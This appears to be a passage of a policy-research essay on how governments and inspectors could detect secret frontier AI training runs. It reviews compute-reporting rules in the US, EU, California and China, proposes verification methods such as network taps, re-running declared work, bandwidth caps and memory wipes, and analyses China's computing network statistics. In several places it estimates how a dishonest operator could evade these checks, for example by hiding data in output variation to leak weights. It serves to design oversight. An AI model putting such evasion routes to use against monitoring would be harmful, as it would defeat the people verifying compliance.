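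The greater difficulty is knowing who the customer is. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. A well-constructed front company could still mislead a provider that asked them. The Bureau can investigate violations, but whether a company must apply for a licence depends first on what it knows.

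Operators already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau is accepting comments on the rule until January 19 and could still change the threshold.

The rule appears to exclude chips that never leave the United States, because it applies to exporting chips or transferring them within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by letting the Bureau regulate remote access. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the text the House of Representatives considered on January 12, and Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill passed by 369 votes to 22. Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025.

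At the end of July 2026 that bill was still awaiting a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The bill would not restrict any customer by itself, because the Bureau would first have to decide which chips, countries and uses to cover. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow.

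### Europe, California and China

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. About 3,250 H100s could perform that much computation in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

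The EU AI Act uses "provider" to mean the developer of a model, and it does not require cloud companies to report their tenants. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers. The Act applies equally to models trained on a company's own chips. It is much weaker against a secret run, because it covers models that a company puts on the European market and largely exempts research done before that point. A developer that kept a model for internal use could argue that it had nothing to report.

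California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal model use to the state. The law covers some risks from models that a company never releases, but it does not require notice of each training run. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because a company's own engineers are most likely to know about a hidden run.

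California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, with a duty much closer to the one Heim and colleagues proposed. It would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer intended to do so, and be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent duty.

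China regulates AI mainly when it reaches the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop such technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so registration does not reveal unreleased models. Separately, China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud providers to verify the real identities of customers of any size. It does not require them to report how customers use the chips.

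| Rule | Who has the duty | Trigger | Who checks | Does it reach a company's own fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers and owners of clusters | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 per second | No inspections | Yes |
| US customer-identification rule (proposed) | Cloud providers | Any foreign customer; a further report if one trains certain large models | Commerce could inspect identification programmes | No |
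| US remote-access rule (in force) | Anyone exporting or transferring the chips | About 760 H100s for a company tied to China or another listed country | Bureau reviews licences and can investigate | Only for companies tied to a listed country |
| US Remote Access Security Act (bill) | Left to later rules | Remote access by a foreign person | Bureau, under later rules | Not an American company's own use |
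| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers | 10^25 FLOP | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | Yes, if the model is for the EU market |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers | 10^26 operations | Attorney general can seek penalties | Yes, but without notice of each run |
| China's generative AI measures (in force) | Companies offering the service | Public service that could influence opinion | Regulator assesses it before release | Not before release |
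| China's anti-fraud law (in force) | Cloud providers | Any cloud customer | Authorities can penalise providers | No |

Rules for developers apply no matter who owns the chips, so they cover a company that trains on its own, but they depend on the developer to report itself. Rules for cloud providers add a second party that can contradict the customer. That benefit disappears when the developer and the provider are the same company, even if the rules cover internal use.

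### Privacy, cost and lost business

A provider that monitors its customers could expose private information or trade secrets, and a government could misuse the reports. Heim and colleagues argue that these risks are manageable if the rules cover only the few companies capable of frontier training. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies. The provider would also collect only essential information, under strong privacy protections.

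This answers the privacy objection better than the trade-secret objection. The type and size of a job reveal much less than the customer's code, but leading developers now keep the size of their training runs secret too. A rule could reduce the exposure by having providers report only that a job had crossed a threshold. Providers would still know more, but they already know how many chips each customer rents.

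The American proposal of 2024 was much broader than this plan. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of a cloud service could cover almost any online service that lets users enter information. Heim and colleagues also warned that some proposed measures might be too broad and violate confidentiality. A high computing threshold would largely solve the problem for reports on training, but identity checks on every foreign customer would still affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

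The Commerce Department responded to concerns about cost by saying that many providers and resellers already collected the required information, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*. This is plausible for names and payment details. Checking what a job is doing would cost more, because someone has to build a classifier and investigate its false alarms. Heim and colleagues would limit such checks to workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more, so they would probably add little to the customer's bill.

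Foreign customers might also leave. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal could undermine trust in American clouds by making the government appear to interfere with their foreign users. It added that the government had not presented clear evidence that the rule was needed or would work. Heim and colleagues agree that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments, and say their plan needs many countries to adopt it.

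The largest customers would find it hardest to leave American hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing capacity, because few sites anywhere can host a frontier training run. A business that needs a few hundred chips has many more alternatives, so checking the identity of all foreign customers would probably drive away more business than requiring reports only on frontier training.

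## Checking a provider that may itself be hiding the run

A company that secretly trains a model in its own cloud controls the records that would expose the run, so an inspector needs evidence the company cannot edit. If the company declares that a site only serves users, the inspector has to confirm that the site did serve them and that doing so left too few chips free for a large training run.

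Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers, for checking compliance with rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat every layer in use.

| Layer | What the inspector gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Protected logs of what each chip ran | Chip suppliers may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
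| Network taps | A record of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | An estimate of the total work, to compare with the declared work | Needs separate trusted computers to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
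| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect operators could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and declares that all of them serve users. Producing the tokens it delivers takes 20% of the computation the chips could do at their rated speed. All the chips may be serving users at 20% utilisation, or half may be serving users at 40% while the other half are free for training. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the free half could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 15 times the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act and nearly a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

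Both explanations are plausible, because a chip generating tokens spends most of its time reading memory and may be fully occupied at a low utilisation. Counting tokens therefore cannot settle the question. The inspector also needs to know the highest utilisation that the declared service can reach:

free share of chips = 1 − (average utilisation across the site ÷ highest utilisation the service can reach)

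| Highest utilisation the service can reach | Chips left free | What they could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Nothing |
| 22% | 9,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 25% | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 33,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

To measure the highest utilisation, the inspector could run the declared model on a sample of the site's chips, with prompts and answers of the usual length, and increase the load until users would notice delays. The software has to be well optimised, because an inefficient version would make every chip look necessary. If the chips cannot get beyond 20%, producing the tokens takes the whole site, but if they reach 40%, it takes only half of the site's chip time and the other half is unexplained.

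Unexplained time doesn't prove that anyone was training, since a service needs spare chips for its busiest hours. The inspector would next have to find out which machines sent out tokens, when, and how much power each drew. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so a group of machines that drew a lot of power for weeks but sent out few tokens must have been doing something other than running the service.

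Baker and colleagues list part of this calculation as an open research problem, since nobody can yet reliably predict the best utilisation and power draw of a given job on given hardware. Small errors matter at this scale. An inspector who believes the service can reach only 20% utilisation, when it can reach 22%, would overlook enough chips to reach almost three times the EU threshold.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

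The token count also has to come from a source the operator cannot edit. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that sits on the cables between a cluster and the outside world. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data and must produce any part the inspector asks for. A separate secure facility then checks whether that data matches its hash, so the inspector never reads customers' messages.

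Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter in the fibre-optic cable gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The operator could hide messages in spare fields of the traffic or in its timing, so the device overwrites those fields and releases the data on a fixed schedule.

The inspector only has to check a small sample:

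chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks)

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however large the site is. If only 0.01% are false, the inspector needs about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

The device makes it hard to get a trained model out of the site, but it does not detect the training. A company could leave the model inside the cluster or send it out slowly. AI-generated text varies slightly when a computer reproduces it, so inspectors must tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. In the worst case, a fully busy cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 2-terabyte model in less than five days. The design also assumes that the cluster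 has no other way to communicate, such as by radio or through its power lines, so someone has to guard and inspect the site.

Nobody has tested the complete device on hardware. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has tested the hashing part and reports the results in *Network Traffic Hashing*. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but not when they were 512 bytes or smaller. Nvidia's specialised network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Hashing on servers would need roughly one server per link, and data centres are already installing faster links.

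If every chip has its own back-end link, a site of 100,000 chips would need about 100,000 of these servers to record all the traffic between chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a cheaper arrangement for inference. Taps would surround each group of a few hundred chips, enough to serve a complete model, and record only what enters and leaves the group. The same site would have a few hundred groups to monitor, and the records would show which of them produced tokens. A site that openly trains models would need taps around the whole training cluster or on its back-end network.

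### Re-running declared work

A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the device hashed it, but the operator may still have lied about the work behind it. An inspector can test the operator's declaration by repeating a random sample of the work. In Cankaya's design, this happens in an isolated room inside the operator's data centre. The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All three repeat the same calculation, and no result leaves the room unless they agree.

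The clusters can use ordinary AI chips, even though neither side fully trusts them. A small, simple computer gives each chip the inputs but not the result the operator declared, so a compromised chip cannot pass the test by copying that result.

If the operator cannot produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the operator may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. The two sides need to agree beforehand how to tell which, because a dishonest operator could otherwise blame every discrepancy on faulty equipment.

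Honest runs of the same computation often give different results because chips round, so the answer can depend on the order in which they add numbers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids this problem by using whole numbers, and shows that several machines working together can exactly match a simple reference program. It does not yet offer a complete method for catching a dishonest operator. Cankaya and colleagues also point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has published software for reproducible inference on a large commercial model and reports little loss of speed.

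A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, doubts that this would work across a whole fleet, because some operations have no reproducible version, vendors keep much of the software closed, and any update could break exact agreement without anyone noticing. The extra cost would also fall on lawful work, which would give companies a reason to move serious work to unmonitored chips. The objection is strongest for research clusters, where the code changes constantly. A site declared for inference can run a few models on stable software, so its results should be easier to reproduce.

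An inspector can re-run only the work that the operator has declared. If the operator leaves a training run out of its records, the inspector cannot sample it, so re-running work cannot replace accounting for chip time.

### Limiting the links and wiping the memory

An inspector could also make large-scale training impractical instead of looking for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a cap on the links between groups of 128 chips and describes it as especially promising. The cap would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a cable.

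*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, goes further. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Inspectors remove the back-end network from the data centres they monitor and restrict what each rack can send over the front-end network, which carries users' requests.

One online critic estimated that a rack serving text to users needs only a few megabytes a second of bandwidth, and considered capping each rack at 10. The estimate came from a chatbot, so it needs to be checked against real traffic. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send a single trillion-parameter gradient in 8-bit numbers.

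Training that compresses its updates and exchanges them less often would slow down much less. With the methods used for Covenant-72B, each rack would calculate for about five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update. The run would be roughly ten times slower, so 90 days of training would take about two and a half years. The slowdown could be greater, because Covenant-72B had only about 20 participants and a frontier run would involve hundreds or thousands of racks.

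The critic wanted training on monitored chips slowed a thousandfold. Plan A's goal is to leave as little as 0.1% of the world's computing capacity unmonitored. If training on the monitored chips were slowed by more than a thousandfold, a cheat would do better with the unmonitored ones, so slowing it further would achieve little. A tenfold slowdown is far short of the critic's target.

A cap also causes problems for lawful services, since video needs much more capacity than text. A contributor to Plan A also raised a concern about reinforcement learning. If the monitored racks can receive data quickly, they could generate answers for a model while a few unmonitored chips update its parameters and send back new versions.

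Regularly wiping the racks' memory would make hidden training harder, because a run has to keep its current model between steps. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prove that a machine has wiped its memory. The machine fills its memory with numbers that take time to calculate. The inspector then asks for numbers from random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so the machine can return them only if it stored them. All the machines have to do this at once, or the operator could move data from one to another.

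Amodo tested a server with H200 chips and estimates from the results that wiping one server in a GB200 rack, excluding its disks, would take about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would use about 3% of the server's time. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The drive in Amodo's tests wrote about 160 megabytes a second on average, far below its advertised 4,000.

The Plan A contributor suggested keeping disks outside the racks and reloading only approved models after each wipe. If racks were wiped daily, one capped at 10 megabytes a second could send out at most 864 gigabytes between wipes, which is less than one copy of a trillion-parameter model, even at 8 bits per parameter.

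### What the Plan A exchange left unsettled

Plan A also relies on re-running, but the critic objected that showing a program turned certain inputs into certain outputs does not rule out that it was training a model. The contributor replied that operators would be allowed to use only approved models and inference software, so an inspector would just have to confirm that the program was on the list. This answers the objection for a site that serves a few fixed models, but not for a site where many tenants write their own programs.

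Repeating an operator's work to check it creates a secrecy problem. If the inspector's hardware repeats the work, the inspector can see which program is running but might also learn trade secrets or read users' messages. If the operator's hardware repeats it, the secrets are safer but the inspector cannot read the program. Physical isolation might limit a leak to about a kilobit a second. At that speed, leaking a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a short description of a new training method could get out within minutes.

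Another participant suggested that inspectors could, without reading the program, reject any output that took too much input or computing to reproduce. Anyone with a fixed copy of a model can reproduce one of its answers with a small amount of computing and about 2 megabytes of input, enough for a million tokens. Reproducing the result of training on a trillion tokens would take about a million times more of both. The critic found the idea promising but had not yet worked out whether it was sound.

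The inspector could also ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. In the critic's small tests, producing one took more than a million times as long as the calculation itself. The critic thought this overhead would be acceptable if the inspector asked for proof of only one token in a billion.

Experts consulted by the contributor said that every earlier token in the conversation would need its own proof, which could make the method another 10,000 times more expensive. The critic disputed this but conceded that an operator could secretly send out tens of terabytes before it should expect to be caught, not the few gigabytes the critic had first estimated. That is enough for several copies of a trillion-parameter model, so checks this rare would not stop an operator from sending out a hidden model.

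### Sensors and protected chips

Independent power meters could help with compute accounting, but the energy used per calculation varies so much that they could miss large amounts of hidden work. Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, plans to test a combination of measurements on two servers with eight H100s each, according to *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. A separate chip would start before the rest of the server and sign the power readings. A special network card would limit traffic and log measurements of it without recording its contents. Another computer would compare the power readings and traffic measurements with a signed description of the job.

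A government-funded research institute will try to defeat Lucid's system using methods it chooses itself, and Lucid has promised to publish the results even if they are bad. Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. At a fully busy site of 100,000 H100s, that error could leave the work of 10,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Lucid says nobody has solved the problem of scaling such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips.

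Some chips also support confidential computing, which can produce a signed statement that a particular model generated a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers the underlying hardware ready for commercial use and estimates that providers could comply if a regulator required such statements within two or three years. But Amazon's and Google's main services for using AI models do not offer these statements, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes having such a system. The statements also cover only work done using confidential computing, so an inspector would still have to account for the other chips.

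Cankaya would not rely on these statements between rival states, because a manufacturer might help its own government to forge them. Researchers have shown that someone could sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing its chemical composition without adding any parts. Such sabotage is almost impossible to detect. The more hopeful estimate in *Beyond Training* is compatible with this view, because an American regulator checking an American company might reasonably trust Nvidia's chips, while a Chinese inspector would have much less reason to.

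A separate secure processor beside each AI chip could reduce reliance on the chip's maker. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The Plan A critic found little sign of progress by mid-2026.

### Inspectors and staff

Physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and watch who enters a site. They cannot see what a chip is calculating, so they also need access to the code or help from the people who run it.

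*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, several of which would help find a hidden training run. One is to station full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is under way. This would help when the engineers who run a job never see what their company has told the government.

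Rewards could encourage staff to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Where a government is hiding the run, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets countries demand a short-notice inspection of any site, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has used this power, so it is uncertain how well a similar rule would work for data centres.

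### Retrofitting a working fleet

All the technical checks would have to work in data centres that companies have already built. Cankaya wants to use existing parts, install them within weeks or months, and spend less than 10% of what the monitored hardware cost, ideally less than 1%. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends keeping the taps simple enough for people to inspect and doing the complicated analysis on a separate cluster.

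Cankaya does not yet know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, how to install the taps securely, or how to power them. If much of the traffic is unrelated to users' requests, recording and explaining it could cost far more than expected.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that will combine taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. According to Lucid, Amodo's review of the field found that work was not on track in four areas: securing the re-running servers, reporting results, checking that taps are properly installed, and guarding sites. The review also found that nobody had started trying to defeat the re-running systems. In their summary of a podcast about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox urge engineers to build and test kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference.

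Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitored sites, partly because they count shutdown as a solution. They propose putting every AI chip in a monitored facility and combining inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-running. If inspectors still cannot be sure what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. As a last resort, the whole site closes. They expect this to work even if the computing needed for a dangerous model falls so far that a small group of chips would be enough to break the rules. They leave open whether the sensors can cover every kind of chip.

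Cutting the power would certainly stop a training run, but it doesn't give an inspector a way to recognise one. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and political objections, which would be serious if closing a site cut off millions of users.

A partial shutdown would be less disruptive and could help settle the accounting question. At the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, an inspector could ask the operator to switch off half the chips for an hour when demand is highest. If the service needs them all, it will deliver about half as many tokens. If it delivers as many as before, it didn't need those chips, and the operator can leave them off without affecting users.

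## What China's national computing network contains and who can see it

A government that wants to find a secret training run on its territory, or to hide one from other countries, needs to know where the country's AI chips are and who is using them. China's government is collecting this information for an economic reason. It is linking data centres across the country so that customers can draw on their computing power, which CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* compares to drawing on the electricity grid. Matching jobs to distant data centres requires knowing which chips exist and which are free.

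### From "East Data, West Computing" to a national network

Demand for computing in China is concentrated in the eastern provinces, where data centres are expensive to build. The west has more land, cooler weather and plentiful renewable energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the plan to move work west to a March 2020 document from the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency. The project, "East Data, West Computing", started in February 2022 with eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Some hubs are in western provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou, but others cover the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

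The western centres had trouble finding customers. A Beijing industry association cited by Hanso found that customers used only 34–41% of the rack space in three of the clusters, and that many western centres mostly stored data.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030 extends the project into a single national network. In April 2026 China's leadership made it one of "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The hubs remain the core of the network. More than 70 data links connect them with other important regions. Officials have approved 17 regional interconnection nodes, which are meant to let centres with different owners and chips work to common standards.

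Scheduling platforms then assign each job to a data centre based on the job's urgency, budget and the type of chip it needs. They work one level above the schedulers inside each centre. More than 20 scheduling operators joined a national test platform in August 2026, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

Chinese officials call capacity built for AI "intelligent computing" and count it in EFLOPS (10^18 operations a second) or PFLOPS (a thousandth of that). One H100 chip runs at about 1 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives the industry ministry's total as 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, which would require growth of only about 40% a year.

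### Who owns the chips, and who can direct them

The network has many owners. According to Hanso, the largest investors in the hubs include three state-owned telecom companies (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) and two private companies, Huawei and ByteDance. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, several banks and Amazon's cloud business have also invested. China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres. That could power about 7 million H100s, roughly three times the official national total, so data centre capacity is well ahead of chip supply.

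Local governments back many of the smaller centres. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by CAICT, a research academy that works with the industry ministry, finds that use varies widely between centres and singles out those led by local governments or state investment companies as needing improvement. It also says that training large foundation models takes a cluster of at least 10,000 high-end chips, while smaller centres can handle inference and fine-tuning. *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (Zhao, 2026) reports that China had 42 clusters of 10,000 or more chips at the end of 2025. Smaller clusters add to the national total but are of little use for a frontier run unless someone can combine them.

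| Body | Part in the network | Can it decide who uses the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission and National Data Administration | Plan the hubs and oversee the national monitoring and scheduling platform | Indirectly, through policy and scheduling |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets targets and standards, and guides a second platform | Indirectly, through policy and listings |
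| Local governments | Lead construction, back some centres and run city platforms | At centres they control |
| State telecom companies | Build centres and links, and schedule jobs | At their own centres |
| Private cloud companies | Rent out chips and use them for their own work | At their own centres |

Most of what the ministries have built is closer to a marketplace than a chain of command. The industry ministry's platform lists more than 2,000 computing products from over 200 suppliers, and more than 10,000 companies have registered to use it, according to *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (Lin, 2026). The government can see from a listing that a cluster's capacity is for sale, but the owner still decides whether to accept a customer.

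The ministry's action plan for linking computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划*, describes its approach as market-led and government-promoted. It covers "public" computing, including that of the leading computing companies, and aims to link most of it nationwide by 2028. "Public" therefore appears to mean capacity offered to outside customers, whoever owns it. If so, the plan excludes the chips that a company such as Alibaba or ByteDance keeps for its own models, and a company hiding its own run would probably use those chips.

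The government has more direct control over state-owned companies because it can give them instructions as their owner. With a private cloud company, it would have to rely on regulation, informal pressure or any emergency powers it has under other laws. Technical control is also incomplete. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) invited companies to develop software that could manage at least five computing centres in different places by 2026, a modest goal for a country with hundreds of data centres.

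### Two national monitoring platforms

The National Data Administration's test platform is at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reported in June that the platform monitored 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of China's intelligent computing. The platform covers the ten clusters and some capacity outside the hubs. Its screens show in real time where the capacity is, how heavily loaded it is and how much is in use.

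The monitored share has since fallen to 59%. By the end of August the platform covered 1,450 EFLOPS, while the national total had reached 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, according to Gao and Xiang (2026), in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. In about three months, the capacity outside the platform grew from roughly 530 to 1,000 EFLOPS. That 1,000 EFLOPS equals about a million H100s, more than six times the number needed for a training run of Grok 4's size.

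The second system, the China Computing Power Platform, operates under the industry ministry's guidance and includes the marketplace. Lin reports that ten provinces had connected to it by August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026. Lin says problems including scattered capacity, unclear totals and delayed monitoring led to the platform. A province can be connected without being fully monitored, and Lin gives no figure for the share of chips the platform covers.

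Staff at Pengcheng Laboratory see the first platform's data directly. The planning commission and the National Data Administration oversee the network that the platform serves. The industry ministry's data is meant to support policy, regulation and industry. The public and foreign governments receive national totals and a few percentages.

The published descriptions of these platforms include no way to distinguish training from inference, so officials could use the data to find a large block of busy chips but not to tell what the chips were running. A foreign inspector could treat the records only as a declaration to check against chip counts and power readings at individual sites.

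### What one city asks its data centres to report

The port city of Xiamen has published much more detail about what its own platform collects. The Xiamen Computing Power Scheduling Service Platform's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) is a technical guide for data centres that send it daily reports. They include:

- the make, model and rated speed of every accelerator, and the server it is in
- the name, registration number and industry of every company renting capacity
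- how much capacity each customer rented that day, split between Nvidia and Chinese chips
- each customer's use of accelerators, accelerator memory, storage and network bandwidth, for every hour of the day

Data centres also submit their contracts, using a list of codes to identify the type of application. Officials could therefore compare a customer's stated purpose with its measured use. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar check for American providers.

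In these reports, a frontier run would appear as one customer keeping tens of thousands of accelerators busy for weeks with no daily cycle. But hourly averages are too coarse to show the repeating pattern of training steps. The reports also list accelerators and customers separately, so they do not show which accelerators each customer used.

The data centre compiles all of this itself. It encrypts and signs each report, which protects the data on its way to the city but does not ensure that the data is accurate. The system could therefore help catch a tenant hiding a training run, but not a provider that omits its own run from the reports.

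The guide also defines "use" for a whole data centre as the share of capacity the centre has rented out. A centre that has rented out half its accelerators reports 50%, even if they are all idle. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a national utilisation rate of 71.4% for computing facilities of all kinds but does not define the rate. If the ministry uses Xiamen's definition, an inspector could not use that figure for compute accounting, because it would not measure how much computing the chips did.

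Xiamen is one city, and its guide does not establish what other cities collect or how much of this detail reaches Beijing.

### Converting the official totals

At the H100's 16-bit speed, the June 2026 total converts as follows:

2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.2 million H100-equivalents

This is right only if the ministry counts 16-bit operations. If it counts 8-bit operations, the answer is 1.1 million. The evidence favours 16-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the June 2025 figure as 788 EFLOPS and labels it 16-bit, and adding the reported 177% growth produces 2,183 EFLOPS. The National Data Administration also labels its own totals 16-bit.

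| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Source of the figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | China Computing Power Conference | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.6 million |
| Reported in April 2026 | 1,882 | Industry ministry | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Industry ministry | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | National Data Administration | 2.5 million |
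| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | Industry ministry | 9.9 million |

A run of Grok 4's size would take about 7% of the June 2026 total for 90 days.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of a world total of about 20 million. The official total for December 2025 is 1.6 million, or about 8% of the world's capacity, which leaves a gap of about half a million to explain. The official figure of 2.2 million is about twice Epoch AI's estimate, but it is for June 2026, after another half a year of rapid growth.

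An independent count suggests the official figure is plausible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has bought legally (460,000 H100-equivalents), smuggled in (452,000) and made itself (904,000). The total is about 1.8 million, slightly more than the government reported for the end of 2025. ChinaTalk considers it very unlikely that its overall estimate is accurate to much better than a factor of ten, so the close agreement is partly luck.

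### Why the counts differ

Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip business. According to ChinaTalk's figures, these smaller makers have supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the gap.

Smuggled chips could account for the rest. ChinaTalk's 90% range for them runs from 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is wider than the whole gap. Epoch AI also considers the number very uncertain, though it doubts that smuggling adds up to millions of chips. The number of smuggled chips in the official totals is unknown. A data centre might prefer not to report them, although Xiamen's form asks for each accelerator's make and model but not where the centre bought it.

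The official method may also overstate capacity. Xiamen tells data centres to enter the highest value when an accelerator's rated speed is a range, and the form doesn't specify a number format for that speed. A centre that entered the 8-bit speed would roughly double its apparent capacity. If other places collect data the same way, these errors would mostly push the national total up.

Some of the reported growth may come from counting chips that were already installed. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the National Data Administration's total rose by 860 EFLOPS, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei is the leading source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its 2026 production at less than 4% of Nvidia's. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will add about 32 million H100-equivalents. Even if Nvidia made all of them, Huawei would produce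 less than 1.3 million in the year, or about 750,000 in seven months at a steady pace. Other suppliers and chips made earlier could account for the rest of the increase, but so could better records, since many provinces joined the industry ministry's platform during roughly the same period.

Rated speed is also a poor measure of how useful the chips are for training. ChinaTalk's count includes about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market that is much better at inference than at training. It is also unclear how close Chinese chips come to their advertised speeds. The official 2.2 million H100 equivalents would probably train a model more slowly than 2.2 million actual H100s.

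### The "dark pool" claim

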